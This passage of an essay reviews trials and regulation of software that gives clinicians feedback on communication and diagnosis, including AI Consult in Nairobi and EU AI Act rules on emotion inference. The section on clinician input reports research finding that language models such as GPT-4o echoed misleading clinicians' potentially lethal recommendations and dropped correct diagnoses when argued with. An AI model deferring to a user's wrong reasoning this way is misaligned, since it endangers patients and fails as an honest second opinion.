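Both teams also tested a quick blood test for inflammation, which helps doctors judge whether an infection is serious. The test reduced prescribing from 53% to 31% in the Dutch trial and from 48% to 33% in the European one. Learning how to talk with patients changed treatment about as much as this new information about the illness did. Because the trials assigned practices to the training at random, the change in communication very probably caused the change in prescribing. But the doctors learned a set of skills before they saw the patients, including how to ask about worries and expectations, so neither trial shows that a doctor would prescribe differently after a prompt to talk less.

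Automated prompts about conversation have changed treatment in cancer care. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial meant to get oncologists at the University of Pennsylvania to hold more serious-illness conversations, in which a clinician asks a patient with a life-threatening disease what they understand about it and what matters most to them. The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients in nine clinics. All the clinicians had already learned to use a guide to these conversations.

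Each week, software estimated every scheduled patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received an email comparing how many conversations they and their colleagues had held. It linked to a list of up to six high-risk patients they would see the following week. On the morning of each visit, they got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient. All the clinics began without the prompts and started using them in turn, in random order.

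In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed clinics for 40 weeks and found a lasting increase in recorded serious illness conversations once clinicians received prompts. The rate rose from 3.6% to 15.2% of visits with high-risk patients, and from 1.3% to 4.6% of visits with all patients. They also examined the care of patients who died (see table).

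| Patients who died | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded serious-illness conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Received cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Entered intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Only the rise in conversations and the fall in late drug treatment were statistically significant, and the size of the fall is uncertain. Without prompts, 24 of 231 patients received late treatment, compared with 72 of 957 with prompts, so the unadjusted odds were about 30% lower. After Manz and colleagues adjusted for clinic and time period, the odds were 75% lower. Some adjustment is necessary because the clinics started at different times, but the estimate is fragile because adjustment changed it so much and the comparison group had only 24 treated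 patients. Among the high-risk patients, for whom the text messages were meant, the fall was not quite significant (8.3% to 7.2%, P=.06).

The extra conversations may not account for all of the fall in late treatment. They reached about 12 in every 100 patients who died. If those patients were no more likely than others to be due for late treatment, the conversations could have prevented at most 12% of it, or 1.2 percentage points, but the raw fall was 2.9 points. Clinicians may have held the conversations mainly with patients who were about to continue treatment, or held some without recording them. They may also have changed their minds about treatment simply because the software had listed a patient. A prediction that a patient may die within six months is information about the illness, so the trial combined a prompt to talk with something close to clinical decision support.

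Manz and colleagues regard less drug treatment in the last days of life as an improvement, because the drugs can cause side effects with little hope of benefit. But they did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, or report whether the care matched what patients wanted. They also counted late treatment only among patients who died, and only about 35% of the patients the software flagged as high-risk had died by the end of follow-up. If a conversation led a surviving patient to give up a treatment that would have helped, the trial's results on late treatment would not include that loss.

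Other trials suggest that the effect depends on how clinicians get the prompt. Manz and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which training in serious-illness conversations, without automated prompts, did not change end-of-life care. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* describes a trial of 4,450 patients at high risk of dying, in which researchers sent prompts to clinicians, patients or both. Prompting both only marginally increased the number of recorded conversations compared with an active control.

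None of the trials that changed treatment used a live alert. The doctors in the antibiotic trials were trained before they saw the patients, and the oncologists read their emails days ahead and their text messages on the morning of the visit. They could decide what to raise without looking away from the patient, so a clinic may not need to interrupt visits to get this benefit.

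## When feedback carries diagnostic information

The Pennsylvania oncologists received a reminder to talk with a patient, along with a prediction that the patient might die within six months. A small change in what the software reports can also add diagnostic information to communication feedback. The invented messages below could all be based on the recording of the man with the burning chest.

| Message to the physician | What the software used | What she may conclude about the illness |
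|---|---|---|
| You interrupted the patient's opening account | Overlapping speech | Nothing |
| The history may be incomplete | Overlapping speech early in the visit | She may have missed a symptom |
| The patient sounds anxious | Pitch, pace and pauses in his voice | Anxiety may be causing the pain |
| Ask whether the pain comes when he climbs stairs | The transcript | The pain may come from his heart |

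The question about stairs is clearly clinical decision support. The warning about an incomplete history uses the same measurement as the remark about interrupting, but adds a judgment that the diagnosis may rest on too little information. The remark about anxiety describes the patient, and because anxiety can cause chest pain, it is a diagnostic clue even if the designers didn't intend it as one.

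Inflect, the coaching company that advertises "diagnostic risk flags", offers both of these in-between kinds of feedback. It warns of interrupted histories, and its "sentiment drop" feature looks for moments when the tone shifts towards hesitation, confusion or withdrawal.

To report withdrawal, software has to infer a state of mind from the conversation. The man may speak slowly and quietly because he is withdrawing, in pain, or grieving for his brother, or because he always talks that way. Training data can also limit what software detects. ConverSense could not report that a patient had become less engaged than normal, because its training data left out low ratings.

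### Listening for cardiac arrest

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest randomized test of alerts based on live conversation. Dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, who are nurses and paramedics, must recognize a cardiac arrest quickly so that they can tell the caller to start chest compressions. The software analyzed the words of each call and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the system randomly showed or withheld a prominent alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019.

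The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed arrest.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of arrests recognized) | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity (share of other calls correctly passed over) | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software recognized more arrests than the dispatchers did, but fewer than one call in a hundred concerned an arrest, so even with a specificity of 97.4% it produced more than four false alerts for every correct one.

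Blomberg and colleagues analyzed 654 calls in which the software had correctly detected an arrest. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest with or without the alert, while the software took only about 1.4 minutes.

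The trial had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a gain of ten percentage points in recognition, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 32 of the 336 arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added 9.5 points. The published counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and recognized more arrests on calls without them.

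Still, dispatchers failed to recognize 22 arrests that the software had flagged to them. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers often did not act on the alerts and should have had more training. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that the software gave no reasons, so dispatchers could not tell whether an alert was right. She adds that frequent false alerts may have made them reluctant to send ambulances that other patients might need, but stresses that nobody has tested these explanations. If dispatchers had followed every alert during the study, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%.

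An alert that a patient sounds withdrawn would be harder to act on than an alert for cardiac arrest. Dispatchers have an agreed response to an arrest, and a national registry later confirms whether one occurred. A physician may not know how to respond to a withdrawn patient, and may never learn whether the software was right.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Alerts about diagnosis and treatment had a clearer effect at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that checks the notes a clinician types but does not listen to the conversation. It uses GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. OpenAI funded the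 study, and its staff helped analyze and report the results.

AI Consult checks the notes whenever the clinician leaves a key field, such as the history or the diagnosis. It grades what it finds by urgency:

- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before going on, though she can keep her decision.

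The designers added the green tick because clinicians in early testing waited in case an alert was on its way.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that Njeri says she would otherwise have missed.

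From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. Independent physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. The table shows the results after the first month, with error rates calculated here from the published reductions.

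| Stage of care | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Errors were far more common in these notes than cardiac arrests were among Copenhagen's calls, so an alert was much more likely to be right. Graders found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. A clinician who took a green tick as confirmation would still be wrong in about one in five visits.

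The graders judged only what the clinicians had written. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. Two physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly on whether the diagnosis contained an error (0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement). This disagreement would blur the difference between the groups rather than create one, but the longer notes could have exaggerated the difference.

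### Getting clinicians to use the alerts

In the first month, errors in the history fell by 16.7% and errors in testing by 13.8%. The tool made little difference to diagnosis and treatment, where errors fell by 6.4% and 4.3% respectively, and neither fall was statistically significant. Clinicians who could see the alerts left serious problems unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not.

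Penda then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected peers at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved. Clinicians also saw how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda had also made the alerts faster and adjusted their thresholds during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

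Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering some alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. As clinicians learn from an alert to avoid a mistake, the alert can eventually stop interrupting them.

However, the median time with the clinician was longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. Over 20 visits, the difference would come to more than an hour, compared with the nine minutes estimated earlier for live communication alerts. Most of the extra time came in visits with many alerts, where clinicians also avoided more treatment errors.

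Two problems from AI Consult's design stage would also affect a communication tool that warned of incomplete histories. Early versions gave red alerts for missing parts of the history so often that clinicians would have had to change their practice drastically to satisfy them, so Penda loosened the threshold. Designers also tried checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

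### What happened to the patients

In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

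Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They could rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

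Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI Consult, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But clinicians in the two groups diagnosed high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition at similar rates, and there was no clear difference in how appropriately they prescribed antibiotics for fever. Some of the improvement in diagnosis may therefore have been in how clinicians recorded it. Clinicians without the tool may also have learned from earlier versions, which Penda had introduced in 2024.

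The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes seen in the earlier study did not recur. This trial added no incentives for following the alerts, and clinicians may have spent less time on them. Reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow it justified in just 28%.

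### When the advice is wrong

Experiments with wrong advice show how strongly automation bias can affect diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2023) asked clinicians in 13 US states to judge from written cases whether patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

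Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a sound model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a deliberately biased model's predictions, and explanations did not undo the harm. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Explaining the alerts to the Copenhagen dispatchers might therefore have made them follow more alerts without helping them reject the false ones.

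Experience offers radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Radiologists might stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic.

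Language models raise the same problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from a model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without any.

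*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested advice based on a live conversation. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with software playing patients with deliberately difficult cases. In some consultations, chosen at random, a second AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. One of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

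The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and their list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI. The study design favoured the AI, because the physicians working alone could not look anything up.

When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Physicians often made the same mistake unaided, so only the 17-point gap can reflect automation bias. The gap was not statistically significant (P=.09), but Cusacovich and colleagues treat it as a possible sign of over-reliance, which seems fair given the larger effects in other experiments.

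Evidence from real clinics is similar but harder to interpret. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to consult the tool. Reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 of them (58%). When the clinicians' first notes contained a risk, they used the tool's advice to reduce it in only 118 of 547 visits (22%).

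The two percentages are not strictly comparable. In most of the 37 cases that reviewers considered major, the tool had left something out or endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the notes. A clinician who changed nothing may therefore have counted as following harmful advice. The reviewers found no patients harmed as a result.

### How the clinician's words shape the advice

An AI that endorses the clinician's mistake fails as a second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how often this happens. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models in 21 configurations. Each model first diagnosed the case alone, then saw a clinician's reasoning about it and was told to do its own analysis. The reasoning was either an expert's, which included the correct diagnosis, or a misleading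 version, which omitted it and recommended unsuitable next steps.

With the expert's reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often, though they could have copied it from the expert's list. With the misleading reasoning, they listed it an average of 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o, which both AI Consult and the Spanish system used, listed it 29.8 points less often. It also repeated 78% of the misleading clinician's recommendations that raters thought could lead to a patient's death.

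Newer models resisted bad arguments better, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. But some models that resisted bad arguments also rejected good ones. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, while the reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 6% to 7% of the time. When those versions were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they changed their diagnosis in only about a quarter of cases.

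Lopez and colleagues found that when the clinician's text began with a statement that the clinician was not confident, the three models they tested recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. They also suggest that clinicians ask an easily swayed model for its opinion before giving their own. The cases were rare or difficult and the clinicians' reasoning was scripted, so the effects in ordinary primary care could differ.

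That last suggestion is hard to apply to a system that listens to the visit, because the physician's opinion shapes the conversation from the start. If she suspects reflux and asks only about meals and heartburn, the transcript will point to reflux, and the software may suggest the same diagnosis because it has only the evidence she looked for. The patient's beliefs can also lead the software to a wrong diagnosis. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), six models diagnosed about as well from an ordinary simulated conversation as from a written case, but much worse when the simulated patient's account was biased.

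### Labelling the patient's mood

The experiments above tested diagnostic suggestions, not remarks about a patient's mood, so any claim about whether an emotional label could bias a diagnosis in the same way is an inference from them.

Suppose the software correctly tells the physician that the man with the burning chest sounds anxious. Suppose also that 60% of patients with heart pain sound anxious, as do 60% of patients whose chest pain has another cause. The label then gives no information about the cause, so the estimated chance that his pain comes from his heart should stay at the 20% assumed earlier. But if the physician wrongly believes that anxious patients are only half as likely as the average patient to have heart pain, she will lower her estimate to 10% and may skip the electrocardiogram. The label would be especially misleading for this man because he is distressed about his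 brother's heart attack, which is a reason to suspect heart disease.

Several findings make this kind of error plausible. The Rotterdam trainees diagnosed less accurately when a written case described a difficult patient, even though the clinical findings were the same. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* names sensitivity to irrelevant but prominent cues as a major source of biased diagnoses, and a label on the physician's screen would be prominent. The clinicians in the Michigan experiment did no better when explanations showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features.

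A label might influence the physician less than a diagnostic suggestion would, because it doesn't name a disease for her to accept. She can also check the label against the patient, but the radiologists in Dratsch's study could check the mammograms and still followed wrong suggestions.

The same label could also improve the diagnosis. If the physician responds by asking what worries him, he may mention his brother again, and this time she may take it in. She may be more likely to ask if the feedback reads "he may have more to say" than if it reads "the patient is anxious," which she could take as an explanation for the pain.

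Legal limits on inferring emotions aside, a label could also stay in the record after the visit. If an ambient scribe copied "anxious" into the note, the next clinician would read it without having heard the man speak. The label would also reach decision support that works from the notes, such as AI Consult. Lopez and colleagues tested how models adopt a clinician's diagnoses and recommendations, not descriptions of mood, but a model that readily repeats what is in the notes might well attribute his chest pain to anxiety.

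## Whether to keep communication feedback separate from diagnosis and treatment

*Separation* means keeping communication feedback apart from advice on diagnosis and treatment. It is one way to keep a label such as "anxious" from misleading later clinicians and decision support tools. A clinic can adopt any of its four rules without the others. The table applies the rules to the man with the burning chest.

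| Rule | What it would stop | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnostic output | A message that he sounds anxious, or that his pain may come from his heart | A message that the physician interrupted him |
| No alerts during diagnostic work | A buzz while she asks about his pain | A reminder to use teach-back when she explains the plan |
| No data sharing | Passing the anxiety label or the interruption count to a tool that suggests diagnoses | A report that only the physician sees |
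| Learning only | A prompt to call him back about a remark she missed | A monthly summary of how often she interrupts patients |

Products follow some of these rules and break others. ConverSense, for example, does not name illnesses, while Inflect's "diagnostic risk flags" come close to diagnostic advice. Clinicians, designers and regulators have taken positions on parts of the question, mostly while discussing scribes or decision support, but hardly anyone has argued for or against all four rules together.

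### Reasons to separate them

Keeping communication feedback separate from diagnosis and treatment keeps its errors from spreading. Suppose one patient in five is distressed, and software correctly labels 90% of them but also labels 10% of the others as distressed. Among 100 patients, it would apply the label correctly to 18 and wrongly to 8. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would get about eight wrong labels in a five-day week. If only she sees them, each can affect one visit. If the software copies them into the notes, every later clinician can read them. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists a similar danger, that a scribe may mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis.

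A ban on data sharing would stop the software from entering a wrong label in the patient's record, but a physician who believes the label may type "anxious" herself. The ban therefore does little unless the software also gives no diagnostic output. It would also keep useful information from the diagnostic tool. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that decision support show clinicians when expected information is missing. Communication software that had recorded the physician cutting off the patient's opening account could pass that on, and the diagnostic tool could warn her that the history might be incomplete. Under a ban, the diagnostic tool would treat the few sentences he managed to say as his full account.

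Separation would also make communication feedback easier to evaluate. If a tool only counts interruptions and open questions, researchers can check its counts against recordings and see whether patients get to say more. If the tool also suggests diagnoses, a trial of the whole product can't show which part made the difference. The Pennsylvania trial has this problem, because the oncologists' prompts to talk came with a prediction of death. Researchers would still have to measure diagnoses and treatment, because communication feedback alone can affect them.

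Doctors also worry about who is responsible for a decision once software has given advice. In focus groups run by Agur Cohen and colleagues, one participant imagined an AI suggesting a scan that the doctor considered unnecessary, and said that having to justify the refusal "can feel like defending my expertise against a machine". Participants feared that this scrutiny would discourage doctors from going against the software's advice. If communication feedback leaves out diagnosis, doctors have no diagnostic advice to refuse.

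Separation might not protect her from blame, however. If the man later had a heart attack, a stored report that she had interrupted his opening account could count against her. It also would not settle who pays. NHS England calls liability for AI products "largely uncharted" and warns that a hospital trust or practice may end up liable when nobody else clearly is.

Clinicians may accept communication feedback more readily if it doesn't comment on their diagnoses. In the focus groups, developers wanted AI to handle administrative tasks first and clinical decisions later, and physicians wanted to keep the final say. Senior physicians worried most about their autonomy, while junior physicians tended to worry about disruption to their work. But participants expected AI to recommend tests and treatments eventually, so they favored introducing it gradually over keeping it permanently separate from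 clinical decisions. The discussions were about AI in general, though, and a physician might find comments on her manner more intrusive than a list of possible diagnoses.

### Reasons to combine them

Taking a history is part of making a diagnosis, so feedback that changes the history can change the diagnosis, whatever the software displays. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* (Taylor, Sangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI for three connected steps: gathering information about the patient, suggesting possible diagnoses, and later showing clinicians how their diagnoses turned out so that their intuition improves. The paper cites research in which clinicians were quite accurate when their first impressions included the correct diagnosis.

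A physician who cuts off a patient's opening account may never think of the correct diagnosis, which is one argument for combining feedback on interruptions with diagnostic support. In 2019, Elwyn and colleagues similarly expected analysis of conversations to lead to prompts about missed diagnoses. Taylor and colleagues, however, envision feedback on missed diagnoses and habits in using records, not on the conversation itself. They also warn that diagnostic AI needs strict testing because its output varies and it may agree too readily with the clinician or omit essential facts.

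Supporters of separation can reply that they want to limit what the software tells the physician, and that they welcome the effects of better listening. A physician who lets a patient finish may learn from him that his pain comes after meals, and she can then ask more. But if the software displays "probable reflux", she may accept it even when it is wrong, as clinicians in automation bias experiments often did.

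History-taking is harder to fit under the rule against alerts during diagnostic work. If it counts as diagnostic work, the rule forbids live alerts for most of the visit, leaving mainly the closing minutes, when the physician explains the plan and a reminder about teach-back could still help. A looser rule could protect only critical moments, such as an interview with an acutely ill patient. Software would then have to recognize those moments, and a patient having a heart attack may at first describe symptoms that sound like heartburn.

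Keeping communication feedback separate from diagnosis is hardest to defend when the software has evidence of danger to the patient. Suppose the patient says, while the physician is typing, that the pain comes when he climbs stairs, and she does not respond. The remark makes heart disease considerably more likely, and it is in the software's transcript. Under the rule against diagnostic output, the software could report that she talked for two thirds of the visit but could not tell her that pain on climbing stairs may be a sign of heart disease.

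Automation bias, as the FDA describes it, includes errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt her. A physician used to prompts could take their absence as reassurance. A clinic that limits software to feedback on communication would have to make clear to its staff that the software does not check for missed symptoms.

Neither the Copenhagen trial nor the later trial of AI Consult showed a clear benefit to patients, so the evidence that an alert would have prevented the harm is weaker than the example suggests. A tool that checked for missed symptoms would also raise false alarms.

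A compromise would be for the software to quote the patient's remarks that the physician did not respond to, without interpreting them. She would learn about the stairs without the software naming a disease. But if the software listed every unanswered remark, she would have to search through small talk, and if it listed only those that sounded medically important, it would be making a diagnostic judgment.

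The learning-only rule fails in this example. If the physician reads that evening that she missed the patient's remark about the stairs, she has to call him, even if the clinic meant the report only for learning. A more workable rule would limit how managers can use the feedback but let her act on it.

Combining the two kinds of software might also reduce interruptions. Adding live communication alerts to the reminders and drug alerts that clinicians already get would bring the total to about nine per visit. Separate systems could send a buzz about talk time at the same moment as an allergy warning. A single system could rank the messages and move most of them to a summary. If it interrupted only for drug alerts and one other message per visit, the physician would get fewer than two interruptions on average.

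A clinic could rank communication feedback and clinical alerts in one queue without the two systems sharing patient information, because the queue needs only the time and urgency of each alert. Someone would have to decide whether a missed remark about a brother's death outranks an overdue vaccine, and the company that owns the screen may have a commercial interest in that decision. No study seems to have compared one ranked queue with two separate channels, so it is unknown how many interruptions a clinic would avoid.

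### How the law treats three kinds of message

Laws and regulators' guidance only partly match the four rules. The table applies four sets of laws and guidance to an alert that the physician is talking too much, a label that the patient sounds distressed, and a suggestion that the patient may have angina. None of the texts mentions talk time, so the entries are interpretations of more general provisions.

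| Rules | Talk-time alert | Distress label | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, United States | Probably not a medical device | Depends on its purpose and on whether it uses the voice | Exempt if it meets four conditions, but an emergency warning is a device |
| NHS England guidance | May make a scribe a medical device | May make a scribe a medical device if it informs care | Makes a scribe a medical device |
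| EU AI Act | Outside the emotion ban | Legal for patients, but high-risk if inferred from the voice | Outside the emotion ban, but possibly high-risk as a medical device |
| Illinois therapy law | Probably legal with the client's written consent | Illegal for therapists, but the law does not cover physicians | Probably legal if the therapist reviews it |

### Medical purpose in the United States and England

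American law defines a medical device partly by what its maker intends it to do, such as diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A talk-time alert does not appear to have such a purpose, but a vendor who sold the same measurement as a warning of diagnostic risk would bring it closer to being a medical device.

The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some clinical decision support from device regulation. According to the FDA, the software must meet four conditions:

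- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on these conditions, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added requirements that were not in the statute and held back new tools. The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January.

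Under the current guidance, software could read the transcript, list reflux and angina as possibilities and explain why, without being regulated as a device. It could also offer a single diagnosis without the FDA enforcing the device rules, but only when the alternatives are highly improbable, which is not true of this man's pain. A warning that he may be having a heart attack would be the hardest to justify withholding, but it would make the software a device subject to full regulation. The FDA also treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device, because a clinician in an urgent situation is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasons.

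Whether the distress label counts as a device depends partly on its input. The FDA's examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis by analyzing the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences. A label that used pitch and pauses to help diagnose depression would probably be a device too. If the software inferred distress from the transcript, it might qualify for the exemption, and if the label served only to help the physician respond kindly, it might have no medical purpose.

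The FDA regulates products function by function, so a company can sell talk-time alerts and diagnostic suggestions together. American law doesn't require companies to separate the two, but it gives them a reason to keep communication feedback free of diagnostic claims.

NHS England says that a scribe may be a medical device if it gives feedback or suggestions on a consultation, including on the practitioner's performance. An after-visit comment on interruptions could therefore make a scribe a device in England, though it probably would not in the United States. This makes little difference for many scribes, because NHS England considers that summarizing with generative AI probably makes a product a device already. Suppliers on its national registry must hold at least a Class 1 registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Any diagnosis in the output makes the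 product a device, and the manufacturer should seek approval before adding that function.

A physician can also create such functions by typing an instruction to a scribe that accepts free text. NHS England wants suppliers to guard against users asking for diagnoses or for missing parts of a consultation, especially if the product is not a registered device. Speak AI has a ready-made prompt for much the same purpose, which looks for symptoms that the doctor has not followed up. NHS England's guidance comes close to the rule against diagnostic output, but it leaves manufacturers free to seek approval for the functions.

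The learning-only rule may complicate the legal position on recordings in England. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that organisations do not need explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's individual care, as long as they are open about it. Coaching the physician to benefit later patients may not count as part of the recorded patient's care, so a clinic might need another legal justification for it.

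### Emotions in the European Union

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or gestures. Under this interpretation, the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text, probably including transcripts. The interpretation does not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

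The ban protects the physician but not the patient, because only the physician is at work during a visit. Software may tell her that she raised her voice, because the Commission does not count detecting a raised voice as inferring an emotion, but it generally may not tell her that she sounds angry. Companies can't avoid the ban by calling anger an attitude, so a European clinic would have reason to worry about a warmth score like the one ConverSense derives from the sound of the voice.

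The European Commission makes an exception for personal training, and gives a call centre as an example. An employer may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results are not shared with human resources and cannot affect anyone's assessment or promotion. Medical students may practise with it in role-play if the results cannot count towards a grade or certificate. The learning-only rule is therefore close to a legal condition for giving European physicians feedback on their emotions.

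The medical exception is narrower. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices that carry the EU's CE mark, requires an explicit need, and forbids reuse of the data for any other purpose. It also says an employer can't rely on the exception to detect burnout. A hospital would struggle to justify monitoring a physician's irritation as a medical use on the grounds that calmer doctors might treat patients better.

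By contrast, a physician may use emotion recognition on a patient during an examination. If the software infers distress from the patient's voice, the Act classes it as high-risk, which brings additional duties. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that use biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Software that suggests angina could come under the later date. The Act also lists employment as a high-risk use, so a talk-time score might become high-risk if managers used it to evaluate staff.

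These categories are hard to apply to a real recording. The Act counts anxiety as an emotion but not pain, and the man's slow, quiet speech could come from either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the line between moods, emotions and physical states is thin. It also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. A scribe with that feature would be such a tool.

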